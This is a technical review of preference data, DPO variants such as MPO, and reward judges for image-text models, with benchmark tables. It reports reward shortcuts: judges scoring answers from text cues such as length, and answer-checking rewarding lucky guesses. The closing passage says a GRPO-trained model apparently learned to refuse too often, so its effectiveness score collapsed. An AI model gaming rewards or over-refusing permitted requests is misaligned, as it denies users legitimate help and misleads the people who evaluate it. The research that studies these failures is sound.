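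In the closest recent test, Zhou, Yin and colleagues (*VisionFoundry*, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to caption photographs from LLaVA's training data and a language model to write questions and answers from the captions. They then used an image generator to make a new image from each caption. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the photographs and another on the generated images, with the same questions, answers and settings.

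The copy trained on drawings scored higher on all five reported benchmarks. It led by 2.6 points on CV-Bench-3D, which tests depth and distance; by 2.1 points on BLINK, another test of visual perception; and by less than 1 point on the other three. CV-Bench takes its images from existing collections such as COCO, so the benefit isn't limited to generated images.

However, the design favours the drawings. If Gemini's caption mentions two cups but the photo shows three, the answer "two cups" is wrong for the photo but right for the drawing, because the generator worked from the caption. A drawing also tends to make the contents of its caption prominent, while a photo contains many things the caption doesn't mention. The drawings may therefore have won because they matched the text better, which is a real advantage of generated data but not evidence that the images themselves are better.

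Generated images also aren't guaranteed to match their text. In VisionFoundry's main pipeline, a language model writes the question, the answer and the image description together, and Gemini 3 Pro rejects images that don't show what the answer states. Zhou and colleagues checked 140 generated images by hand and found that 31 were wrong. The filter caught 30 of these, but it also rejected 10 correct ones. Without the filter, the model scored lower on three of five benchmarks after training on 1,000 examples than it had before. Synth-Align uses an older generator and has no comparable check.

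The filter can be the model being trained rather than a stronger one. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B checked its own training images, which came from an open generator, its CV-Bench-3D score rose from 66.0 to 75.2, compared with 76.5 for the original pipeline. The filter only has to check one stated fact at a time, as with RLAIF-V's single claims.

Other comparisons are less controlled, and their results are mixed. *SynthVLM* (2024) reports better results than LLaVA on most measures after pretraining on 100,000 generated images, 18% as much data as LLaVA used, but the captions and selection process also differed. *SIMIT* (2026) compares generated examples with real ones retrieved to match a question. The real examples generally helped more, especially for documents, but the generated ones did better for maths and science. Retrieved examples come with their own questions, so the images are not the only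 difference. *GMAIL* (2026) reports that models represent generated and real images differently, and adds a training step to bring those representations closer together.

These studies all concern imitation or other kinds of training. No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have made the same comparison for preference tuning. The results may not apply there, because a preference pair depends on a contrast between two answers, and a generated image can affect both.

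Nam and Jeong avoid the question because ViPSy uses generated images only to find visual cues and runs DPO on the original photographs. Their results also depended little on the image generator, with an average hallucination score of 3.72 for their preferred one and between 3.86 and 4.50 for three others.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could take existing preference pairs about photographs, generate a replacement for each photo from a detailed caption, and train one model on the photos and another on the generated images, keeping the answers the same. Before training, they would need to check every generated image against both answers. If the generator added a spoon to a table with two cups, for example, the rejected answer "two cups and a spoon" would become correct, and the pair would train the model to reject it.

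## Pairs made by checking the final answer: MMPR

The judge in Synth-Align can't check whether an answer fits the image, but this doesn't matter for questions with a single known answer. If the answer to a geometry problem is 30 degrees, a program can compare the last line of each solution with "30" and ignore the rest. Researchers first made preference pairs this way for text-only maths and science problems. The developers of InternVL, a family of open image-text models, then did the same for questions about images.

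### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

Self-rewarding training had improved maths and reasoning less than other skills. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the self-judging with an answer key. Llama 2 70B Chat wrote 30 solutions, each with reasoning and a final answer, to each of about 7,500 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. A program marked a solution as right if its final answer matched the known one, then paired right solutions with wrong ones, making ten pairs per problem. After training on these pairs, the model wrote new solutions to the same problems, and the process repeated.

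The loss is DPO plus a term that rewards the model for making the chosen solution more likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the solution, and Pang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.

Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round and to 81.6% after four. Plain DPO on the first round's pairs reached only 61.8%, and imitating the right solutions reached 65.2%, so the extra term and the wrong solutions both helped. During plain DPO, the right solutions became less likely, which the DPO loss allows. During imitation, the wrong solutions became more likely along with the right ones, presumably because the two look similar.

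Generating new solutions also helped more than making additional pairs from the old ones. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave an accuracy of 74.8%, while a second round with new solutions gave 78.0%. Accuracy also rose on two other tests, from 77.8% to 86.7% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and from 12.5% to 20.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

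### The same check for questions about images

In *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted to fix a problem they found in InternVL2-8B and several other open models, which did worse when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. On MathVista, a test of maths problems with images, InternVL2-8B scored 58.3% with direct answers and 56.8% with step-by-step reasoning. Wang and colleagues blame imitation training, in which a model always continues from correct text. In use, the model continues from its own text, errors included, and a long chain of reasoning gives it more chances to go wrong.

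The MMPR dataset takes images and questions from existing collections on science, charts, maths and text recognition. InternVL2 models write up to 32 solutions to each question, which yield at most 15 pairs, each with one right and one wrong solution. A solution without a clear final answer counts as wrong. This part of MMPR has about 2.5 million pairs.

Wang and colleagues left out everyday photographs and documents at this step because simple rules can't reliably check answers about them. If the answer key has "sofa" and the model answers "a couch", the program would mark a correct answer as wrong, and DPO would then make that answer less likely.

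### Finishing an answer without the image

For questions without a checkable answer, Wang and colleagues use Dropout Next-Token Prediction. The model's answer when given the image becomes the chosen answer. The program then cuts that answer in half and has the model complete it without the image, which gives the rejected answer. If the first half is "There are two cups on the table", the model might continue with "and a spoon lies next to them". This part of the dataset has about 750,000 pairs.

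This method resembles BDHS, Apple's method of masking the image to provoke errors, but cuts each answer only once and doesn't check whether the completion is any worse. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to say where a woman in a picture is. The first half of the answer already places her in a public park, and the completion written without the image reaches the same conclusion. DPO therefore makes an answer with the right conclusion less likely.

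The pairs still reduced hallucination. Wang and colleagues took prompts and chosen answers from RLAIF-V and changed only the method for making rejected answers. On Object HalBench, 18.4% of InternVL2-8B's answers contained an invented object before training. The figure fell to 7.6% with their completions, 7.3% with RLAIF-V's own rejected answers and 10.5% with POVID's method. On MMHal-Bench, 31.3% of answers contained a hallucination with their completions and 32.3% with RLAIF-V's rejected answers, a difference of one answer on a test of 96 questions. The main advantage of their method is that it takes about 571 tokens to generate a pair, compared with 993 for RLAIF-V, which checks every claim separately.

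The Object HalBench figure depended on where the answer was cut. It was 9.3% when the model kept only the first quarter of the answer and 11.6% when it kept three quarters. Wang and colleagues suggest that an early cut makes the rejected answer too obviously bad, and a late cut leaves it too similar to the chosen one.

### Mixed Preference Optimization

Wang and colleagues found that DPO on a large number of these pairs could make the model repeat itself and give poor reasoning. Their loss, Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), therefore has three parts:

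$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MPO}} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_p + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_q + \mathcal{L}_g$$

The preference loss $\mathcal{L}_p$ is ordinary DPO. The generation loss $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the same extra term that Pang and colleagues used. The quality loss $\mathcal{L}_q$ scores each answer separately instead of comparing the two. If $d(y)$ is an answer's log-ratio from the DPO loss, then

$$\mathcal{L}_q = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, d(y_w) - \delta\big) - \log \sigma\big(-(\beta\, d(y_l) - \delta)\big),$$

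where $\delta$ is a running average of earlier rewards. The first half has the same form as mDPO's anchor.

In the two-cups example, the DPO loss is the same whether the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers change by +2 and −4 or by −1 and −7. With $\delta = 0$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the quality loss is slightly higher in the second case, as it should be (1.148 versus 1.111). The generation loss differs much more, and is 1.5 higher in the second case if "two cups" is two tokens long.

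Wang and colleagues compared the losses by training InternVL2-8B on pairs from M3CoT, a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions with images. The table shows accuracy on the M3CoT test.

| Training | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 57.0 |
| Imitation of right solutions | 65.7 | 68.5 |
| DPO | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| DPO and quality loss | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| DPO and generation loss | 76.4 | 78.9 |
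| All three | 77.7 | 79.1 |

Plain DPO raised both scores, but the model still scored lower when it reasoned first than when it answered directly. Adding either of the other two losses fixed this, and using both made little further difference. On the full MMPR dataset, the three-part loss beat DPO with the generation loss on five tests and lost on three, so the case for including the third loss is weak.

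The number of pairs mattered more. The M3CoT training set has only 7,861 questions, but accuracy kept rising as Wang and colleagues increased the number of pairs from 10,000 to 100,000. Tülu 3's developers had found no benefit from making more pairs out of the same text prompts. The results may differ because two wrong solutions to a problem often fail in different places, so the model can learn something new from each pair. The test questions also came from the same dataset as the training questions, which makes gains easier.

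### Benchmark gains

| Test | InternVL2-8B | With MPO | InternVL2-76B | With MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3CoT | 59.3 | 79.2 | 65.4 | 82.0 |
| MathVista | 58.3 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| MathVision | 20.4 | 25.7 | 23.7 | 30.6 |
| MathVerse, problem in the image only | 20.4 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 37.7 |
| MMMU | 51.2 | 54.0 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| MM-Vet | 54.2 | 56.2 | 65.7 | 69.5 |
| MMHal-Bench score | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

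Both models improved on every test, and the larger one often gained more. Most methods for reducing hallucination had not been shown to work at this size. The gain of about 20 points on M3CoT is the least informative, because MMPR includes M3CoT's training questions.

On MathVista, most of the improvement came from imitation. With step-by-step reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 56.8% before training, 64.2% after imitating MMPR's chosen answers and 67.0% after preference training with MPO. On POPE, the step-by-step scores at the same stages were 82.9, 84.0 and 88.1, so most of that gain came from preference training.

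MMPR contains no text-only data, but the average score on 13 text-only tests rose slightly, from 62.1 to 63.0. Scores rose most on TheoremQA, a set of hard science problems (from 15.6 to 20.8), and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format (from 52.3 to 56.4). The IFEval gain makes sense because MMPR rejects any solution that fails to state its answer in the required form. The score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 73.2 to 71.0.

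### Right answers from wrong readings

Checking only the final answer can miss errors in the steps before it. Suppose a chart shows profits of 40 in one year and 60 in the next, and the question is which year was better. A model that reads the bars as 45 and 55 still picks the right year, so its solution is chosen despite the misreading. If the model reads both bars correctly in another solution but names the wrong year, that solution is rejected even though the reading was correct. Faulty reasoning can go unnoticed in text-only problems too, but there the model receives the numbers as text and doesn't have to read them from an image.

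Multiple-choice questions make this much more likely. If a model guesses at random among four options, about 8 of its 32 solutions will be right, enough to produce the full 15 pairs from a question it can't answer. Pang and colleagues noted that lucky guesses must have added noise to their ARC data and that accuracy improved anyway. But their model already got 77.8% of those questions right, so it was seldom guessing at random.

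Some questions in MMPR don't need the image. One of its sources is ScienceQA, where a text-only GPT-4 had answered most of the image questions correctly. In an example pair from the MMPR paper, the question is why a person might own a teddy bear with a ribbon, coloured pencils and a patterned blanket. The question itself lists the objects, and a photo couldn't show the "correct" answer, which is that the bear was a gift and the owner likes art. A model can learn to prefer that answer from the text alone, which is the problem mDPO was designed to fix.

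It is unclear how often MMPR's chosen solutions reach the right answer despite misreading the image. The gains on POPE and MMHal-Bench suggest that training on MMPR didn't make perception worse overall, but those gains may come from the 750,000 pairs completed without the image. People could estimate the rate of misreadings directly by checking the visual claims in a sample of the chosen solutions.

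### From MPO to reinforcement learning in InternVL

MPO soon became a standard stage in InternVL's training. In *InternVL3* (April 2025), Zhu, Wang and colleagues released seven models with 1 to 78 billion parameters, trained first by imitation and then with MPO. They built them on language models that had received no instruction tuning, so InternVL3 inherited no earlier alignment.

The *InternVL3.5* report (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025), which has the same first author as the MMPR paper, keeps MPO and adds reinforcement learning after it. The MPO stage uses a newer version of MMPR with about 200,000 pairs, roughly one-sixteenth as many as the first version. For the reinforcement learning stage, the team used the stored solutions to estimate how often a model gets each question right, kept questions with an accuracy between 20% and 80%, and added questions from other datasets, for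 a total of about 70,000.

In the second stage, the model writes a group of new solutions to each question. A solution $y_i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the score

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

and training makes solutions with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two of eight solutions are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right solution scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, there is no difference to learn from, which is a good reason to remove very easy and very hard questions. The filter doesn't remove lucky guesses, however, because random guessing among four options has an accuracy of 25%.

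Wang and colleagues describe DPO as an offline form of reinforcement learning. With an answer key the two are close, since both make right solutions more likely than wrong ones. The main difference is that DPO's pairs come from stored solutions, while reinforcement learning generates new ones throughout training. Reusing stored solutions to train several models saves computation, but Wang and colleagues say that stored solutions limit how good a model can get. They report that a model needs fewer steps of reinforcement learning and reaches higher scores if it is trained with MPO first.

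InternVL3.5-8B averaged 60.3 on seven reasoning tests, up from 44.3 for InternVL3-8B. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the two-stage training. But the newer model also uses a newer language model and was trained to imitate long worked solutions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the two-stage training.

The largest InternVL3.5 model averaged 66.9 on the reasoning tests, up from 54.6 for the largest InternVL3 model, which has a third as many parameters. But its score on HallusionBench, a hallucination test, was slightly lower, at 57.3 compared with 59.1. Too much else changed between the models for this to prove that answer checking harms perception, but it is what one would expect if the training rewards right answers regardless of how the model read the image.

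### AMALIA-VL's mixture

Glória-Silva and colleagues, a smaller group, used these resources to train AMALIA-VL, the model for European Portuguese from June 2026. They combined the 100,000 examples from InternVL3.5's MPO data with 100,000 that they made themselves. Most of the remaining examples concerned safety.

AMALIA-VL's developers made their own pairs by having the model answer prompts from its earlier training data. A stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, then improved the answers with small edits, which kept them close to what AMALIA-VL would write. This gave 32 candidates for each prompt. A model from the Qwen3 family scored them, because Gemma might have favoured its own edits. The prompts covered every type of task except drawing boxes around objects. MMPR's answer key can't cover this range because it leaves out photographs and documents.

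DPO modestly raised the average over 18 tests in Portuguese, from 54.5 to 55.1, with gains on 11 tests and losses on 7. The score on OCRBench, a text recognition test, rose from 59.0 to 62.4, and a test of spatial understanding rose from 53.7 to 57.0. ChartQA fell from 67.8 to 66.5, and both captioning scores fell slightly. Glória-Silva and colleagues think DPO helped text recognition because those tests depend heavily on the style and format of answers.

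The score on MathVision, the test closest to MMPR's purpose, rose only from 12.2 to 14.0, while InternVL3.5-8B scored 38.1 on the same Portuguese version. Glória-Silva and colleagues attribute this to a lack of long worked solutions in Portuguese. Another possible cause is that they used plain DPO on data that InternVL's developers had made for MPO. The M3CoT results suggest that leaving out MPO's other two losses hurts step-by-step reasoning. Glória-Silva and colleagues didn't train on each source of pairs separately, so we can't tell what InternVL's data contributed.

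### Who uses pairs and who uses verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards spread quickly among image-text researchers in 2025, after DeepSeek-R1. In August, the InternVL3.5 report named GLM-4.5V and Keye-VL among the open models whose developers had turned to reinforcement learning to catch up with commercial models. According to the report, open models trailed most in text tasks, reasoning and the use of software.

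But developers kept using preference pairs. Qwen2.5-VL had a DPO stage in February 2025, InternVL3 used MPO in April, InternVL3.5 used both kinds of training in August, and AMALIA-VL used only DPO in June 2026. These four models are a small sample. An and colleagues list 13 models released between February 2025 and May 2026 that accept images and answer only in text, and only two of these four are on that list. It is too early to call either method standard.

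Verifiable rewards suit maths and science problems and chart questions, where the answer is a number, a letter or a short phrase. AMALIA-VL's developers used preference pairs for captions, conversation and refusals of harmful requests. These tasks have no answer key, so they still need a judge.

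## Training an image judge on text preferences: RoVRM and MSRL

Training an image judge normally requires image preference pairs, which are much scarcer than text pairs. Much of what makes an answer good, such as following instructions and reasoning soundly, is the same with or without an image. Several groups have therefore trained image judges largely on text preferences, which tests whether the data, in addition to the methods, carries over to images.

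### Text, then captions, then images

In *RoVRM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) turn LLaVA-1.5-7B into a reward model in three phases. They train it first on text preference pairs from UltraFeedback, then on image preference pairs with a caption in place of each image, and finally on the 83,000 pairs of RLAIF-V with their images.

In the caption phase, the reward model can learn to check answers against descriptions of images before checking them against the images themselves. For the two-cups photo, the prompt would be "What is on the table?" plus a caption such as "a wooden table with two cups". People wrote the captions for COCO photographs, and GPT-4o mini wrote the rest.

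Some text preferences may conflict with what makes a good answer about an image, so Wang and colleagues select the text pairs. For each pair, they compute the gradient of the reward model's loss, which is the direction in which training on that pair would move the parameters, and compress it into a shorter vector $g$. A text pair's score is its average distance from a sample of $n$ caption pairs:

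$$c_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{OT}\big(g_i^{\text{text}},\, g_j^{\text{caption}}\big)$$

Optimal transport (OT) measures the least effort needed to turn one vector's values into another's. RoVRM keeps text pairs with low scores because they would train the model in much the same way as the caption pairs. It selects caption pairs the same way, by comparing them with the image pairs. About 20,000 text pairs worked better than 40,000.

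The researchers tested the reward model by having it pick the best of eight answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B and by using it for reinforcement learning on the same model. The AMBER columns show the percentage of descriptions that contain a hallucination.

| Phases in the judge's training | AMBER, best of eight | LLaVA-Bench, best of eight | AMBER, after RL | LLaVA-Bench, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
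| No judge | 37.1 | 66.7 | 37.1 | 66.7 |
| Images | 29.0 | 73.6 | 29.1 | 72.8 |
| Captions, images | 26.7 | 71.3 | 35.0 | 73.0 |
| Text, images | 24.9 | 78.0 | 28.2 | 76.1 |
| Text, captions, images | 23.9 | 82.0 | 23.4 | 78.3 |

The text phase matters most. Without it, the caption phase barely improves LLaVA-Bench scores and seems to make hallucination worse in reinforcement learning. When the judge only picked among answers, AMBER coverage rose from 50.3 to 53.2, so the improvement there doesn't come from the model saying less. After reinforcement learning, coverage fell to 48.2.

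It's less clear that carefully selecting the pairs is worth the effort. The carefully selected data did best in both tests, but using all the data beat a random selection in one and did worse in the other. In the best-of-eight test, using all the text and caption data gave a LLaVA-Bench score of 80.6, and a random selection gave 77.2. In reinforcement learning, the random selection had an AMBER hallucination rate of 24.3%, almost as good as the careful one, while using all the data gave 32.2%.

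A judge trained on 5,000 image pairs after the text phase roughly matched one trained on all 83,000 image pairs alone. With no image pairs, the results were worse, especially in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues also applied the same training phases and data selection to DPO. Their version lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER from 22.2% with ordinary DPO to 17.6%, and coverage rose slightly. Text preferences can therefore help an image-text model directly as well as through a judge, although LLaVA-1.5 is an old model and starts with many errors to remove.

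### A judge that reasons before it chooses

Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, apply the same sequence to a newer kind of judge. Theirs reads two answers, writes out its reasoning and ends with a choice between A and B. Every preference pair records the right choice, so the pair itself provides a verifiable reward:

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{accuracy}}$$

Each term is 1 or 0, so a judge that writes its output in the required form and picks "two cups" over "two cups and a spoon" earns a reward of 2. But a judge that guesses is right half the time, so this reward can also reinforce bad reasoning, as it can with multiple-choice questions.

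The text stage first trains the judge to imitate 40,000 examples that include written explanations, then uses reinforcement learning on 400,000 text pairs. The second stage uses 20,000 pairs in which captions by GPT-5 replace the images or videos. The judge gets an extra reward of 0.2 for correctly naming the type of task. Some of the earlier text pairs stay in the training data so that the judge doesn't forget them.

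A distillation step then links the captions to the images. The judge is given a caption and generates several judgements of the same pair. The majority choice becomes the label, and the explanation with the highest confidence that agrees with it becomes the training example. Next, the judge learns to generate both the caption and the explanation when given the image without the caption. The last stage is reinforcement learning on 20,000 pairs with the original images or videos.

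Wang and colleagues removed one step at a time from the training of an 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 model. The table shows accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a set of human-labelled pairs about general requests, hallucination and reasoning.

| Training of the judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image data only | 57.2 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 66.6 |
| All stages | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
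| Without the text stage | 62.7 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Without RL on captions | 73.2 | 76.3 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| Without distillation | 72.4 | 75.8 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| Without RL on images | 70.8 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 72.6 |

The text stage adds 7.1 points, more than twice as much as any other step. Some of that gain may come from the 40,000 explained examples, because they were removed along with the text pairs. The judge without the last stage still beats the one trained only on image data, but it wasn't trained purely on text, since the distillation step included images. That step also trained it to reproduce GPT-5's captions, so it may have learned some perception from a stronger model.

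The breakdown by category is probably too noisy to show what kind of judgement the text stage improves, because two sizes of the same model gave very different results. Most of the 8-billion-parameter judge's overall gain came from general requests, and its accuracy on hallucination rose by less than 4 points, which would fit the idea that text teaches a judge more about good writing than about images. But the 4-billion-parameter judge improved more on hallucination, where its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 80.5%, than on general requests, where it rose from 56.6% to 62.4%.

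### Text datasets against image datasets

A more direct test is to train one judge per dataset, as *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Every judge could accept images, but the ones in the last three rows learned only from text pairs. The first two columns of scores come from VL-RewardBench, and the others from Multimodal RewardBench, which has about 5,000 pairs and also covers knowledge, maths and coding.

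| Preference data | Type | Hallucination | General requests | Safety | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | Image | 92.4 | 71.7 | 81.7 | 79.5 |
| MMPR, later version | Image | 95.5 | 80.0 | 97.7 | 84.0 |
| R1-Reward | Image | 78.4 | 79.8 | 38.2 | 84.1 |
| UltraFeedback, clearest pairs | Text | 62.6 | 56.9 | 60.2 | 85.8 |
| Tülu 3 | Text | 60.4 | 63.4 | 94.7 | 83.0 |
| OLMo 2 | Text | 57.6 | 72.5 | 85.4 | 85.6 |

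Judges trained on text pairs did as well as those trained on image pairs on ordinary questions about images. On hallucination, they were 16 to 38 points behind and not far above the 50% expected from guessing. This is about what one would expect, since a text pair never requires the judge to notice that a spoon is missing from a photo. Dataset size, which ranged from about 63,000 to 2 million pairs, can't explain the gap, because judges trained on RLAIF-V did very well on hallucination with only 83,000 pairs.

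Zhang and colleagues say that text data improves judgements about safety and maths, but their scores only partly support this. MMPR gave the best safety score, and R1-Reward, a mixture of image datasets, gave the best maths score (79.0, against 72.8 to 76.7 for the three text datasets). The table above omits the VL-RewardBench reasoning scores because, for each text dataset, the published figure equals the average of the scores in the other two categories, which suggests an error.

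Little transferred in the opposite direction, from images to text. Adding image pairs to a mixture of text pairs didn't make Qwen2.5-VL-7B better at judging text, and a text-only model trained on the same text pairs judged text better than it did. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping a separate judge for each kind of prompt.

### Merging a text judge into an image-text model

It's also possible to move text preferences into an image judge with no further training. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, start from two models that grew out of the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B. One is Llama 3.2 Vision, which accepts images, and the other is a text reward model. In the simplest version of their better methods, they add up what each model learned since the two split:

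$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{vision}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{reward}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Suppose a parameter is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in the vision model and 0.47 in the reward model. With $\lambda = 1$, the merged value is $0.50 + 0.06 - 0.03 = 0.53$. The merged judge keeps the vision model's image encoder and the reward model's numerical output.

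On VL-RewardBench, the vision model chose correctly in 42.9% of cases and the text reward model in 38.9%, both worse than guessing. The best merged judge reached 59.7%. With a written description of each image, the text reward model reached only 43.8%, so merging did more than supply it with a description. Without the image, the merged judge's accuracy fell to 44.5%, which is good evidence that it uses the image.

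A score of 59.7% is still poor. Li and colleagues also used 400 examples from RLAIF-V to choose settings such as $\lambda$, so the method still needs a little image preference data. When the same judge picked the best of eight answers to MMMU-Pro, a set of hard academic questions with images, its picks were right 30.3% of the time, compared with 29.2% for random picks and 32.1% when it judged without the images.

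### Judges that decide from the text

The danger is that a judge can score well by reading only the answers. mDPO's no-image experiment had shown this for DPO, and Apple's reward models had failed badly on each other's datasets. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) connected these findings in *The Devil Is in the Details*. They trained reward models from InternVL2-8B on VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, and tested each on held-out pairs from the same dataset, with and without images.

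| Images in training | Images in the test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

Removing every image lowered scores by 1 to 3 points on average. On pairs from the other two datasets, the average score of the judges trained with images fell from 91.4% to 68.1%, and the POVID judge scored below 50% in one case.

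To check that text cues were behind this, Li and colleagues trained a second judge on the same pairs without images. They split each new dataset into pairs this text-only judge got right and pairs it got wrong, then measured the ordinary judge's accuracy on both groups. It was 14.2 to 57.5 points higher on the pairs the text-only judge got right, with an average gap of 39.5 points. Some gap would appear anyway because some pairs are harder than others, but 39.5 points is large.

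Length is the most obvious cue. The chosen answer is the longer one in 68% of RLHF-V pairs and 32% of POVID pairs, so a length rule learned on one dataset fails on the other. But text-only judges stayed accurate on pairs balanced for length, so there must be subtler cues too. In POVID, the planted errors often come with details the question didn't ask for, and a judge can learn to reject those details without checking whether they are true.

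Their remedy keeps the text-only judge during training and gives more weight to the pairs it gets wrong, because those are more likely to require the image. This raised average accuracy on the other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% without new data, though that is still well short of 91.4%.

Judges that write out their reasoning can have the same problem. *MJ1* (2026) describes how a model attends less to the image as its output grows, and the verdict comes at the end. MSRL's judge writes a caption before reasoning, which may help by putting the visual details into words early. But the ablations of RoVRM and MSRL remove training stages, not the image, so they don't show whether heavy training on text makes a judge attend less to images.

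One could test this by editing the image and checking whether the verdict changes, but *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) points out that an unchanged verdict is ambiguous. If someone paints out one of the two cups and the judge still prefers "two cups", it may have ignored the image, or it may have used the image but failed to detect the edit. Ignoring the image calls for different training data, while missing the edit calls for better vision, so a test has to measure separately whether the judge can detect the change.

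### How accurate judges are now

The table shows accuracy on VL-RewardBench, and the average is over the three categories. The scores for general-purpose models come from MSRL and date from March 2026 or earlier, so the newest models may well do better.

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 62.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.1 | 70.7 | 60.8 | 66.5 |
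| GPT-5 mini | 60.2 | 76.5 | 76.0 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.6 | 78.9 | 86.7 | 73.4 |
| MSRL, 8B | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
| BaseReward, 7B | 68.6 | 92.2 | 81.8 | 80.9 |

BaseReward, the final judge by Zhang and colleagues, was trained on 2.8 million text and image pairs. Adding a second judge with a different base model raised its average to 82.9. A 7-billion-parameter reward model beats Gemini 3 Pro here, but the lead may not mean much, because the results on text cues show how well a reward model can do on pairs that resemble its training data. BaseReward's hallucination score is also suspiciously high compared with those of the other models.

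The order reverses on Multimodal RewardBench, where Gemini 3 Pro averages 91.1 and MSRL 80.5. BaseReward's published score there, 72.8, is averaged differently, so it isn't directly comparable. BaseReward scored 50.3% on coding, close to chance, and Zhang and colleagues found no single dataset that helped much with coding.

*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* cites an accuracy on the successor benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench 2, of 75% to 80% for the strongest model and over 90% for people. It also cites evidence that judges favour the more informative of two answers even when the image contradicts it, which would be the wrong choice for the two cups and the spoon. According to the same paper, giving judges the image raises their accuracy on VL-RewardBench by less than 5%. The merged judge, however, gained 15 points from the image.

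General requests remain difficult for judges that do well on other tasks. Gemini 3 Pro gets 86.7% of the reasoning pairs right but only 54.6% of the general ones. This may be partly because people disagree more about which answer to an open request is better, in which case no judge could get close to 100%.

### Better judges and better answers

A judge's accuracy matters mainly because developers use judges to train other models. Zhang and colleagues used BaseReward as the judge in reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with questions that had known answers. They compared this with training that only checked the model's answers against the known ones.

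| Reward | Hallucination test | LLaVA-Bench | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.1 | 82.3 | 61.8 |
| Answer checking | 46.3 | 80.3 | 63.1 |
| BaseReward | 45.4 | 84.0 | 60.9 |
| Both | 47.5 | 85.0 | 64.3 |

Checking answers against known ones improved maths but hurt conversation, and using the judge had the opposite effect. The combined version gives a reward of 1 to an answer that matches the known answer and otherwise uses BaseReward's score, mapped to between 0 and 1. A wrong answer with a raw score of 4 would still get about 0.98, almost as much as a right one, but the combination gave the best result on all three tests.

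In *Beyond Reward Scoring* (October 2026), Zou, Hong and colleagues question whether a separate judge is the best use of preference pairs. Their method, PrefMind, trains two copies of Qwen3-VL together, one as a critic and the other as a writer. The critic compares two answers and explains its choice. The writer reads the explanation and makes its own choice, and the critic then reconsiders. If both agree with the human label, the writer tries to improve on the preferred answer, and the critic decides whether the new answer is better.

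The training data was 39,369 image preference pairs from two datasets, so PrefMind doesn't test transfer from text. Zou and colleagues tested transfer between image datasets by measuring accuracy on five other sets, covering safety, general answer quality and judgement by criteria written for each example. They also measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the two training datasets. The table shows the average over all seven sets.

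| Model size | Before training | Ordinary reward model | PrefMind's critic | PrefMind's writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 56.4 | 69.8 | 73.2 | 64.5 |
| 4B | 69.3 | 79.8 | 76.9 | 72.6 |
| 8B | 68.0 | 77.7 | 72.2 | 72.8 |

An ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs was the better judge at the two larger sizes. The average includes both familiar and new datasets, so it doesn't show how much accuracy either method loses on new ones.

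The writer nevertheless gave better answers than models trained with standard reinforcement learning at those sizes. Its average over eight measures of answer quality was 73.3 at 4 billion parameters and 76.4 at 8 billion, compared with 72.0 and 74.7 for the best standard method. At 2 billion parameters it scored lower than the best standard method, 59.3 compared with 61.3. GRPO, one of the standard methods, shows how a numerical reward can go wrong. On a safety test, it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's safety score from 43.7 to 70.7, but the model's score for effective answers fell from 92.2 to 24.0. Zou and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to refuse too often.

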